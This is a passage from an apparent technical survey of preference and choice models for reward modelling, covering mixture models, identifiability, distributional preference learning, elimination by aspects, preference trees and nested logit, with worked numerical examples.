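Evidence from inside reward models is mixed. For each of four criteria, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) identified the ten internal components that contributed most to the score on comparisons about that criterion. In a single-score model, the lists for different criteria had an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical lists. In ArmoRM, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.58, which suggests that it handles the criteria more differently. However, a component's contribution didn't predict how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced that component's activity. This check used only one pair of answers per criterion. The software also averages ArmoRM's 19 outputs by default, so the overlap figures are weak evidence about whether any particular label is correct.

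Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether reward models' representations contain information about six criteria. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict ratings from its representation. No reward model ranked near the top on all six criteria. In a separate test with ten reward models, those whose representations predicted a criterion better also tended to produce language models that did better on it, with correlations above 0.8.

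These correlations are weaker evidence for separate criteria than they appear. The ten reward models differed in size and amount of training data, so the better ones may have been better on every criterion. A representation can also contain information about helpfulness that the "helpfulness" output doesn't use.

A more direct test would use pairs of answers that people rate differently on helpfulness but equally on everything else. The helpfulness output should predict which answer people find more helpful, and do so better than the safety or correctness outputs. It should also give nearly the same score to two answers that differ only in length or tone. The pairs need to come from new prompts and raters, because an output can match ratings like those in the training data by relying on cues that happen to accompany helpfulness there.

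## Inferring which criterion decided each comparison

The multi-criterion models described so far learn their criteria from ratings or look for them in the ways answers differ. A mixture model treats the criterion behind each comparison as a missing label and tries to infer it from the choices alone. With K criteria, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ × σ(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B))

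where πₖ is the share of comparisons that criterion k decides, sₖ(A) is A's score on that criterion, and σ is the logistic function. The annotator who switches criteria 60/40 is an example with K = 2. There the scores were known and the choices followed from them. Fitting a mixture means working backwards from the choices to the scores and shares, and Fang and colleagues describe these models as notoriously difficult to analyse.

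### One round of expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit models with missing labels. It divides each recorded choice among the criteria in proportion to how well each one explains it, then refits each criterion's scores to its share of the choices, and repeats these two steps.

Suppose the 60/40 annotator has compared each pair of answers 1,000 times, with results that match the true probabilities. As a first guess, let each criterion decide half the comparisons, with scores for A, B and C of 0, 0.5 and 1 on criterion 1 and of 4, 2 and 0 on criterion 2. The first step gives:

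| Recorded choice | Number | Probability under criterion 1 | Probability under criterion 2 | Assigned to criterion 1 | Assigned to criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 554 | 0.378 | 0.881 | 166 | 388 |
| B over A | 446 | 0.622 | 0.119 | 374 | 72 |
| C over A | 529 | 0.731 | 0.018 | 516 | 13 |
| A over C | 471 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 101 | 370 |

In the first row, criterion 1 gets 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.881), or 30%, of the 554 choices. The comparisons of B with C give the same numbers as those of A with B.

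The second step fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to each of the last two columns. Each criterion's new share is the fraction of all choices assigned to it:

| | First guess | After one round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criterion 1 | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| Gap between neighbouring answers on criterion 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gap between neighbouring answers on criterion 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 4 |

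A round of EM never makes the recorded choices less probable, so the new mixture fits better even though criterion 2 has moved away from its true scores. Further rounds may not correct this. Three answers supply only three choice probabilities, while the mixture has five unknowns: two score gaps for each criterion and one share. Very different mixtures can therefore fit equally well:

| | Share | Scores of A, B and C | Ranking |
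|---|---|---|---|
| True criterion 1 | 60% | 0, 1, 2 | C, B, A |
| True criterion 2 | 40% | 8, 4, 0 | A, B, C |
| Alternative criterion 1 | 65% | 1.75, 0, 0.78 | A, C, B |
| Alternative criterion 2 | 35% | 0, 20, 10 | B, C, A |

The two mixtures have no ranking in common, but both predict that the annotator chooses A over B 55.4% of the time, B over C 55.4% and C over A 52.9%.

### When choices can reveal the criteria

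A model is identifiable if unlimited data would fit only one setting of its parameters. For a mixture of two criteria, comparing more answers helps because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of unknowns. Four answers give six pairwise probabilities for seven unknowns, and five answers give ten for nine unknowns.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that five answers are almost always enough. They wrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used computer algebra to check one example with five items. Its only solutions were the true mixture and the same mixture with the two labels swapped. A result from algebraic geometry extends this to nearly all other scores and shares, and induction extends it to more items. Randomly drawn parameters would have zero probability of being an exception, a property called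 generic identifiability. The proof doesn't cover three or more criteria.

One exception occurs when two criteria each decide half the comparisons and each answer's score on one is the negative of its score on the other. Every pair then splits 50/50, regardless of the size of the score gaps or the number of answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also considers two equally common groups whose scores can change without affecting any choice probability. It proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much the score gap between two answers varies across users.

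The two results are compatible because the first allows rare exceptions and the second doesn't. In practice, though, mixtures close to an exception take a lot of data to identify. If the shares in the example are 51/49 and the score gap for a pair is 1, annotators choose the more common criterion's favourite 50.5% of the time. Telling this apart from 50% would take tens of thousands of comparisons of that pair.

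A third claim appears to contradict the theorem about five answers. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotators, and rankings of at least three answers are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Chidambaram and colleagues, who call for "ternary" feedback. The claim and the theorem make different assumptions about the types. Ten answers can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways but provide only 45 pairwise choice probabilities, too few to identify an arbitrary mix of rankings. Limiting the mix to two Bradley-Terry models removes nearly all of this freedom.

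| What the mixture may contain | Data | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Bradley-Terry criteria, at least five answers | Choices between two answers | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Two Bradley-Terry criteria, at least four answers | Choices of the best of three answers | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Any mix of rankings of three answers | Choices between two answers | No |
| Any mix of rankings of three answers | Rankings of all three | Yes |
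| Any mix of rankings of four answers | Rankings of three at a time | No |

The last row shows that rankings of three aren't always enough. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, so there are 23 unknown shares, but the four groups of three provide at most 20 independent probabilities.

Rankings help because they link several judgments that share a hidden cause. If that cause is the annotator's type, several comparisons from the same person provide a similar link. This doesn't work when one person switches criteria between comparisons, though a ranking of three would still help, but only if the annotator uses one criterion throughout.

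*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that annotators may disagree because their preferences differ in lasting ways or because they were forced to choose when they had no preference. If 60% choose A, it could be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% are indifferent and choose at random. Letting annotators declare a tie would help separate these cases.

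All these results assume that we know the exact probabilities for repeated comparisons of the same answers. Typical reward-modelling data lack such repeats, so a mixture model can recover the criteria only under the assumption that similar answers have similar scores.

### Several orderings in language models' choices

Chawla and colleagues had far better data for fitting a mixture. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders with four prompt wordings, sampled repeatedly, and labelled the options with random letters. For the car dilemmas, they also used human choices from the earlier Moral Machine experiment.

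They first tested whether a single ordering could explain the choices. They measured how far each group of three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the average shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated datasets, where the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between their average win rates. The real shortfalls were significantly larger, even when prompt wording and order were held fixed. Average win rates track hidden scores only approximately, so a very small excess is weak evidence against a single score. The excess was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas.

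Their mixture adds random guessing to each ordering, because language models sometimes refuse to choose and say that they are picking at random:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B))]

Here αₖ is the probability of a coin flip when ordering k applies. Chawla and colleagues fitted the model with Bayesian sampling rather than EM. Sampling produces many plausible parameter settings instead of a single best one. The model allowed up to five orderings, with a prior that favoured using few of them.

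To test predictions, they divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The mixture therefore had to predict choices between items that were never compared with each other in the data used to fit it. In most combinations of language model and task, it did at least as well as a Bradley-Terry model with or without random guessing. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

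This is good evidence that one score is not enough for some of these choices. It is weaker evidence that several orderings are the reason, because both alternatives in the test were single-score models. A model in which the pair determines how the chooser compares the items might have predicted the choices just as well. The number of orderings also had little relation to how badly strong transitivity failed:

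| Language model and task | Excess shortfall from strong transitivity | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, car dilemmas | 0.086 | 2.85 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, car dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 0.012 | 2.00 |

The effective number weights each ordering by its share, so rarely used orderings add little. In three of these rows, the mixture converged to one ordering even though the choices clearly violated strong transitivity, so something other than a mix of orderings probably caused the violations.

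An ordering the model finds also need not be a criterion. The human choices in the car dilemmas produced three orderings. The largest, with a 59% share, favored children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them. These look like different moral criteria, although they may belong to different people. But in the city task, two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings ranked Denver third of the 50 cities, while its main one ranked it 41st. The city question has a correct answer, so these orderings reflect inconsistent knowledge rather than different criteria.

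The shares are uncertain because different combinations of πₖ and αₖ can fit the data equally well. Multiplying out the formula shows that choices depend on them only through πₖ(1 − αₖ), the share of comparisons that ordering k decides without a coin flip. For example, two orderings might each have a 50% share, with guessing 20% of the time. The choice probabilities would be exactly the same if the shares were 60% and 40%, with guessing a third of the time under the first ordering and never under the second. The data can't distinguish these cases, so the prior determines which shares are inferred.

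Chawla and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with known orderings. It worked well with up to three orderings and less well with five, and it failed when noise dominated or when many orderings were highly correlated. Criteria in reward modelling are often correlated too. DeepSeek-R1's effective number of 4.89 for the car dilemmas warrants caution because it is near the maximum of five. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence of what the orderings represent.

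### Shares that depend on the prompt

MiCRo, by Shen and colleagues, applies a mixture to new prompts and answers. It adds several scoring outputs to a frozen reward model of 3 billion parameters, along with a small network, the router, that reads the prompt and sets each output's share. Training minimises

loss = average of −log Σₖ πₖ(x) × σ(sₖ(chosen) − sₖ(rejected))

plus a term that discourages the router from relying on one output. Gradient descent replaces the two steps of EM, but the logic is similar: the more an output contributes to explaining a choice, the more it learns from it.

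To create data with hidden criteria, Shen and colleagues started from answers rated on several criteria. They turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons, removed pairs where every criterion favoured the same answer, and pooled the rest without recording which criterion applied. Different outputs then became accurate on different criteria. On RPR, a test set for personalised preferences, the best output for each criterion was right 92.1% of the time on average. This figure is optimistic because Shen and colleagues used the test results to pick the best output for each criterion.

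In practice, the router has to choose the outputs. A second stage of training therefore gives it about 50 examples per criterion in which the prompt states the criterion. For each example, it compares how well the outputs predict the choice and sets

new weight of output k ∝ old weight × exp(−loss of output k / τ)

where a smaller τ means a faster shift towards the outputs that did well. The router then learns to predict these weights from the text. The results were:

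| Training data | Test data | Single score | Mixture with fixed shares | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| 700,000 general comparisons | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The fixed-share mixture has identical results on all nine RPR criteria in the second and third rows, even though the training data differed, so one of the two sets of results is probably a reporting error.

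MiCRo's large advantage in the second row depends on training data with many deliberate conflicts between criteria. When trained on general comparisons, it beat the single score by only about 1 percentage point. The comparison also favours MiCRo because the single-score model didn't get the extra examples with stated criteria. MiCRo can learn useful scoring functions without labels, but it needs some labels to learn when to use them.

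### When the pair selects the features

In the mixtures above, the criterion doesn't depend on which two answers the annotator compares. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two items on the features that stand out most for that pair. Each item has known features, and one set of weights w applies to every comparison:

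log odds of A over B = Σ w_f × (A's value on f − B's value on f), summed over the selected features f

Their rule selects the t features on which the two items differ most. In the example with cubed differences, the ratings for correctness, brevity and safety were (2, 1, 0) for A, (0, 2, 1) for B and (1, 0, 2) for C. With t and all weights set to 1, A beats B because they differ most in correctness. Similarly, B beats C on brevity and C beats A on safety, which creates a cycle with log odds of 2 at every step. If t were 3, all features would count and every comparison would be a tie.

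This model is much easier to fit than a mixture. The selection rule determines which features each comparison uses, so the only unknowns are the weights, and fitting them is ordinary logistic regression. The weights are identifiable if and only if the differences on the selected features span every direction in feature space. If the rule never selects a feature, that feature's weight remains unknown. However, developers have to know the features and the selection rule in advance. Bower and Balzano chose t using validation data and left learning the rule to future work.

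Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of how compact US legislative districts look. The training data contained 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs. Among the 48 groups of three districts that could be checked, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and three violated the moderate version, but none had a majority cycle. They then used the fitted weights to rank the districts on all features and compared the result with rankings that people had made separately. On six of seven test sets, their model agreed better with these rankings than a Bradley-Terry model using all features did. On one of those six, the average rank correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the Bradley-Terry model.

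The two models performed about equally well on a dataset of shoe comparisons. Each question in that dataset asked about a single attribute, such as sportiness or comfort, which may have given people less opportunity to switch between features.

### A spread of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, doesn't try to identify the hidden criteria. It estimates how much an answer's score varies between them. In one version, each answer's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, so that

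P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a score difference divided by a distance, which is the form that He and Natenzon showed to be equivalent to moderate stochastic transitivity. The model can therefore fit some choices that no single score can, but not a majority cycle.

The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, and it can produce cycles. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But both versions draw the two answers' scores independently, while a real criterion applies to both answers at once. The model can therefore show that an answer is controversial, but not which answers people judge by the same criterion.

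Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of score variation that the answers themselves explain. In the normal version of their method, it was 89% for HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, 77% for its harmlessness comparisons and 53% for the two combined. The method thus detected, without criterion labels, that the combined data mixed two criteria.

The spread also allows a cautious way of scoring. Instead of an answer's average score, a developer can use its 1st percentile, which is low if the answer does very badly under some criterion. On the jailbreak test described earlier, with training on both halves of the data, this made a large difference:

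| Scoring method | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from penalising answers with uncertain scores. Modelling the spread alone did not help, since both averages did worse than the single score. Knowing which criterion applied to each comparison would help more than this penalty, because the model trained only on the harmlessness half was even better at rejecting harmful answers.

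### Stating the criterion

If developers tell annotators which criterion to use and give the reward model the same information, the model does not have to infer the criterion. The criterion becomes part of the prompt, and one score per answer can be enough for each combination of prompt and criterion.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, examined how well this worked with the models of the time. They showed that the error in a predicted score gap is at most the model's error when it knows the true criterion plus the difference between its predictions under the true criterion and the one it assumes. A model that judges accurately under a stated criterion therefore only has to identify the right one.

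RPR, a dataset built to test the first part, has more than 20,000 examples in which each preference reverses under a different criterion. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better answer depends on whether the criterion is nutritional and historical facts or economic impact. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples, and people who saw the criterion agreed with 97% of a sample of 100 labels.

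Without the criterion, an existing reward model scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. With the criterion in the prompt, it scored 86.7%, and a version that Pitis and colleagues trained further, partly on similar examples, scored 98.5%. These examples were easy by design, and other tests showed that reward models could fail to follow instructions. When the instructions called for deliberately bad answers, the original model still chose the ordinarily preferred answer in 64.8% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Further training reduced this to 51.8%, but a model that followed the instructions should have scored well below 50%.

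Finding the right criterion was harder. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 to infer a criterion for each Chatbot Arena comparison from the prompt and the two answers. Adding these criteria raised the further-trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When they also told GPT-4 which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but the inferred criterion could then reveal the choice.

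Several choices by the same user provided more useful information. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons according to five invented user profiles, then infer each profile from some of those labels. The further-trained model averaged 52.8% accuracy without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. This works because a profile stays the same from one comparison to the next. If an annotator changed criteria between comparisons, earlier choices would be much less useful for predicting the next one, and the annotator would have to state the criterion each time.

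## Preference trees and choice by elimination

Picking a criterion at random for each comparison can produce a majority cycle, as it did for the 60/40 annotator. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, described a different kind of random switching that never produces one. He treated each option as a set of aspects, which are valued features that an option either has or lacks. An answer to a coding question might have the aspects "runs without errors", "explains each step" and "under 200 words".

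Every feature has a positive weight, and the chooser works in rounds:

1. Pick a feature that at least one remaining option has, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Drop every option that lacks it.
3. Repeat until one option remains.

*Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) gives the example of a diner who rules out expensive dishes, then dishes with meat, then dishes without pasta, and ends up with mushroom ravioli. On another evening, the same diner might first rule out dishes without pasta. If the remaining dishes all have the same features, the diner picks one at random.

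Kohli and Jedidi (2015) showed that the outcome is the same if the chooser first draws a random order of all the features, with heavier features tending to come first, and then works down the list. Each order ranks the options much as a dictionary sorts words. Elimination by aspects is therefore a mixture of rankings, as in the snack example, but the feature weights determine each ranking's share.

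### Why shared features cancel

With two options, A and B, let a be the total weight of the features that only A has, b the total for B, and c the total weight of the features they share. A wins at once if the chooser picks one of A's own features. A shared feature eliminates neither option, so the chooser starts again with the same chance of ending up with A. Therefore

P(A over B) = a/(a + b + c) + c/(a + b + c) × P(A over B)

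and solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

The shared weight c cancels out. According to the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*, the psychologist Frank Restle had already proposed this rule for two options in the early 1960s. The slides illustrate it with a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the same trip to Paris plus a dollar. Everyone prefers Paris with the dollar to Paris without it, because the plain trip has no feature that the other lacks. But the dollar hardly matters to someone undecided between Paris and Rome. A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this, because a score gap large enough to make the dollar decisive in the first choice would make it decisive in the second too.

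### Two similar answers and a different one

Suppose answers A and A′ explain a theorem with the same worked example, which has weight 3, while B uses a diagram. Each answer also has one feature of its own:

| Answer | Shared feature | Unique feature | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A′ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | None | 4 | 4 |

The worked example cancels when A′ competes with A, but counts in full when either of them competes with B:

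| Choice | Weights that count | Elimination by aspects | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ over A | 2 and 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| A over B | 4 and 4 | 50% | 50% |
| A′ over B | 5 and 4 | 55.6% | 66.7% |

In the last column, the first two percentages are taken as given and their odds are multiplied to get the third. The true figure is lower because A′ is twice as good as A only on the features that distinguish them. The true choices have a cycle sum of 0.47 and violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no model with one score per answer fits them.

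If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put B above A, even though people choose A and B equally often when comparing the two. A's average win rate is 41.7% and B's is 47.2%, because A often loses to its near-copy. Raising the weight of A's unique feature to 1.2 would give A a slight majority over B, but the fit would still rank B higher.

The snack choices that Si analyzed fit the same structure. If the fruit snacks have a feature of weight 100, the two chocolate snacks share a feature of weight 134, KitKat has a unique feature of weight 22.6, and M&M's has one of weight 4.3, the formula gives all three observed percentages. This exact fit is not a strong test, because only the ratios of the weights matter, which leaves three free weights to fit three percentages. But if the fruit snacks shared a feature with either chocolate instead, no set of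 positive weights would fit.

### Why majorities cannot cycle

A wins more than half of its comparisons with B if and only if a is greater than b. Adding the shared weight c to both sides doesn't change which is larger, and a + c is simply the total weight of A's features. Writing W for an option's total weight,

P(A over B) > 1/2 if and only if W(A) > W(B)

The majority always favours the option with more total weight. Total weight is one number per option, so the majorities can't form a cycle.

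The formula for the probability itself can also be rearranged:

P(A over B) − 1/2 = [W(A) − W(B)] / [2 × (a + b)]

The denominator measures how different the options are, since a + b is the weight of everything they don't share. The expression is a score difference divided by a distance, the form that He and Natenzon proved equivalent to moderate stochastic transitivity. Elimination by aspects therefore always satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, though it can violate the strong version.

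Random switching does not cause cycles here because each feature contributes linearly. A feature adds its weight to W(A) − W(B) if only A has it, subtracts the same amount if only B has it, and otherwise adds nothing. The 60/40 annotator responded nonlinearly to score gaps, and Tversky's threshold rule ignores small gaps, so both can produce cyclic preferences.

The proof requires all annotators to use the same weights. If their weights differ, each annotator's majority choices are consistent, but the group's can still form a Condorcet cycle. As in the earlier models, the weights can change with the prompt without invalidating the proof.

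The proof also covers only choices between two options. When people choose among all three answers, the features have a total weight of 10:

| Answer | Chooser picks its unique feature first | Chooser picks the shared feature first, then the unique one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| A′ | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | Impossible | 40% |

A and B are equally popular when A′ is absent, but B is twice as popular as A when A′ is present, which violates Luce's choice axiom. Adding A′ takes 30 percentage points from A, which it resembles, and only 10 from B. The same mechanism solves the red bus–blue bus problem. If the buses share nearly all their weight, the second bus takes passengers from the first and hardly any from the car.

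### Arranging the features in a tree

Elimination by aspects is impractical in its general form because any group of options might share a feature, and n options form 2ⁿ − 2 possible groups, excluding the empty group and the full set. In *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986), Hauser calculates that ten options allow 1,022 features, and that the 160 car brands then on sale would have allowed more than 10⁴⁸.

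Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed preference trees in 1979 to make the model manageable. Each option is a leaf of the tree, each branch carries a feature, and an option's features are those on its path from the root. A tree with ten leaves has at most 18 branches. The example above forms a small tree in which one branch of weight 3 splits into A and A′ and a separate branch leads to B. A preference tree is different from a decision tree that splits on an answer's ratings.

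Features in a preference tree can't partially overlap. If two features share any option, one of them must occur only in options that also have the other. In Hauser's example, cars divide into Japanese and American and then into makes, but this tree no longer works once consumers count some Hondas as American. Likewise, if some short AI answers cite sources and some don't, and the same is true of long answers, "short" and "cites sources" can't both be branches of one tree.

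Tversky and Sattath also described a more orderly procedure, the hierarchical elimination model. The chooser starts at the root and picks a branch with probability proportional to the total weight of that branch and everything beyond it, then repeats this at each fork until one option is left. In the example, the branch leading to A and A′ has total weight 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the chooser takes it 60% of the time, and picks A′ in two thirds of those cases. The chooser therefore ends up with A′ 40% of the time, the same as under elimination by aspects.

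They proved that the two procedures always agree on a tree. To see why, take one branch from the root. Let its own feature have weight v, let the features beyond it have total weight J, and let T be the total weight of the whole tree. Write p for the probability of choosing some answer x on this branch when only the branch's answers are available. Elimination by aspects can reach x in two ways:

- The chooser picks the branch's own feature, with probability v/T. Only the branch's answers remain, and x wins with probability p.
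- The chooser picks a feature further along the branch, with probability J/T. This leaves the same answers as picking that feature with only the branch available, so x again wins with probability p on average.

The total is p × (v + J)/T. This matches the hierarchical rule, which is to choose a branch with probability proportional to its total weight and then choose within it. Repeating the argument at each fork completes the proof.

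Since the procedures lead to the same choices, choice data can't show which one people use. Tversky and Sattath thought elimination by aspects suited decisions with no natural order, such as picking a film, and the hierarchical procedure suited decisions with an obvious first step, such as whether to fly or take the train.

### The link to nested logit

Economists had developed a similar model, nested logit, to predict how people travel. It groups similar options into nests. Each option has a score w, and each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Within a nest, people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(w/λ), and they choose between nests in proportion to

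strength of a nest = [Σ exp(w/λ)]^λ

where the sum covers the options in the nest. When λ is 1, the nest has no effect and the model reduces to multinomial logit, which is Luce's choice rule for any number of options and Bradley-Terry for two. As λ approaches 0, adding a second equally good option to a nest barely increases its strength.

Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, proved that preference trees and nested logit models are equivalent. For any setting of one model, some setting of the other gives the same choice probabilities. They worked upwards from the leaves, setting the two models' probabilities of taking each branch equal at each fork, then solving for the feature weights or the nest parameters. Batley and Daly had proved the equivalence for three options and two nests in 2006.

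The equivalence holds only for one fixed set of options. In the conversion formula, the weight of a branch depends on the combined strength of all the options in the nest, so it changes when an option drops out. For the three answers, a nested logit model reproduces all three pairwise percentages if A and B have scores of 0, A′ has a score of 0.223 and the nest of A and A′ has λ = 0.32. For choices among all three, however, the same model gives B 41.2% instead of 40%.

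The difference can also appear in pairwise choices. Suppose the branch contains a third answer, with a unique feature of weight 4. Matching the tree's choices between A, A′ and B requires λ = 0.32, but matching those between A′, the new answer and B requires λ = 0.49, so no single nest reproduces them all. Reward-modelling data consist of many small choice sets, for which preference trees and nested logit are similar but can make different predictions.

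For two answers, nested logit has a particularly simple form:

log odds of A over B = [w(A) − w(B)] / λ

where λ belongs to the smallest nest that contains both answers, and is 1 if they have no nest in common. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which similar answers get a magnified score gap. Since dividing by a positive number never changes the sign, the majority always prefers the higher score, and nested logit can't produce majority cycles either.

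### Fitting the weights and choosing the tree

Once the tree is fixed, maximum likelihood estimates the weights. For each recorded comparison, the loss is

loss = log(1 + weight unique to the rejected answer / weight unique to the chosen answer)

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities, so a tree of ten answers has 17 free weights, compared with nine free scores in a Bradley-Terry model.

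Bradley-Terry is the special case in which no answers share a branch. Tomlinson and Benson prove this by giving each option a single unique feature with weight exp(score). Researchers can therefore use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether adding a shared branch improves the fit to the data by more than chance would explain. In the example with A, A′ and B, the expected test result reaches the usual 5% significance threshold only after about 220 comparisons of each pair.

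Finding the right tree is harder than estimating the weights. Ten answers can form more than 34 million different trees in which every fork has two branches, so researchers usually start with a simple tree and add branches one at a time. Kohli and Jedidi did this with data on 210 people travelling between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne by plane, train, bus or car. They first separated air from ground travel, then separated the bus from the train and car. The weights of the individual modes depended on travel time, cost and the traveller's circumstances. They repeatedly fitted each model to 90% of the choices and predicted the rest:

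| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Correct predictions on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 9 | −174.2 | 73.3% |
| Nested logit | 11 | −169.1 | 70.3% |
| Preference tree | 11 | −150.7 | 81.6% |

The tree predicted best, but its branches were chosen by repeated tests on the same small dataset, which makes the statistical results look more favourable than they should. Its train–car branch also had so little weight that travellers would pick that branch's feature first in only 0.0013% of choices.

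The tree and the nested logit model perform differently in the table because both include details of the journey and traveller. If a weight in the tree depends on travel time, λ in the equivalent nested logit model must depend on it too, but the fitted model had a constant λ. Without these details, both models had a log-likelihood of −283.76. Kohli and Jedidi offer this as confirmation of their theorem, but it is weak confirmation because any model, including multinomial logit, has the same log-likelihood if it reproduces the overall shares of the four modes.

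Other evidence for trees also comes from outside AI. Hauser reports that Tversky and Sattath successfully applied trees to choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey. Lehmann and Moore (1991) combined a tree with Luce's model in *A Combined Simply Scalable and Tree-Based Preference Model*. In what they call a small illustration, the combined model predicted soft-drink preferences significantly better than Luce's model alone.

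### Which choices reveal the branches

If two answers share a branch, the direct and indirect odds between them differ. When people compare A′ with A directly, the odds of choosing A′ are 2. The indirect odds, calculated from comparisons of each answer with B, are only 1.25, because the worked example they share counts in favour of both against B and brings their odds closer together. Under Bradley-Terry, the direct and indirect odds would be equal. To find branches, researchers need to compare similar answers both with each other and with the same outside answer. Typical reward-modelling datasets lack such comparisons.

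Comparisons among three answers don't always show which two a preference tree should group together. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 82%. A tree that groups A with B fits these figures exactly, and so does one that groups B with C. Deciding between the two trees requires comparisons with more answers.

The problem is worse when the answers are equally good. If A and A′ both had a unique feature of weight 1, every pair in the example would split 50/50. Bradley-Terry would fit perfectly with three equal scores, and no number of pairwise comparisons would reveal that A and A′ share a branch. Asking for the best of the three would reveal it, because B would win 44.4% of the time and A and A′ 27.8% each, whereas equal scores would predict a third each.

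*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for a model in which the options' values follow a joint normal distribution. Correlations between values represent similarity, as shared branches do in a tree. For example, someone who likes one film may tend to like its sequel. Pairwise choices cannot identify these correlations, even with unlimited data, but choices of the best of three options can. A tree is easier to identify from pairs only because it rules out most patterns of similarity in advance.

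They tested the model by showing it one person's ranking of four items and asking it to predict that person's choice between two others. The table gives median accuracy:

| Data | One score per item | Correlated values, fitted to pairs | Correlated values, fitted to best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal average values and strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Sushi, ranked by every participant | 66% | 65% | 68% |
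| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Choices among three options were essential in the simulation but made little difference on real data, where some items were simply more popular than others. Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of items. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the single-score model recommended two kinds of tuna, while the model fitted to best-of-three choices recommended tuna and sea urchin, giving people who dislike tuna something they are more likely to enjoy. A developer who wants to show users two different answers faces the same problem.

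Kohli and Jedidi similarly advise using data in which a pair of options stays the same across several choice sets while the other options vary. A logit model fits choices among a car and two buses, or between a car and one bus, but it can't fit both together, and only data that include both sets show this.

### What a version for AI answers would need

Language models often produce near-copies, which is a clear reason to try these choice models on AI answers. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argued that human preferences for text violate Luce's axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example with 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Luce's rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Nested logit reduces this to 56% if the paraphrases share a nest with λ = 0.1.

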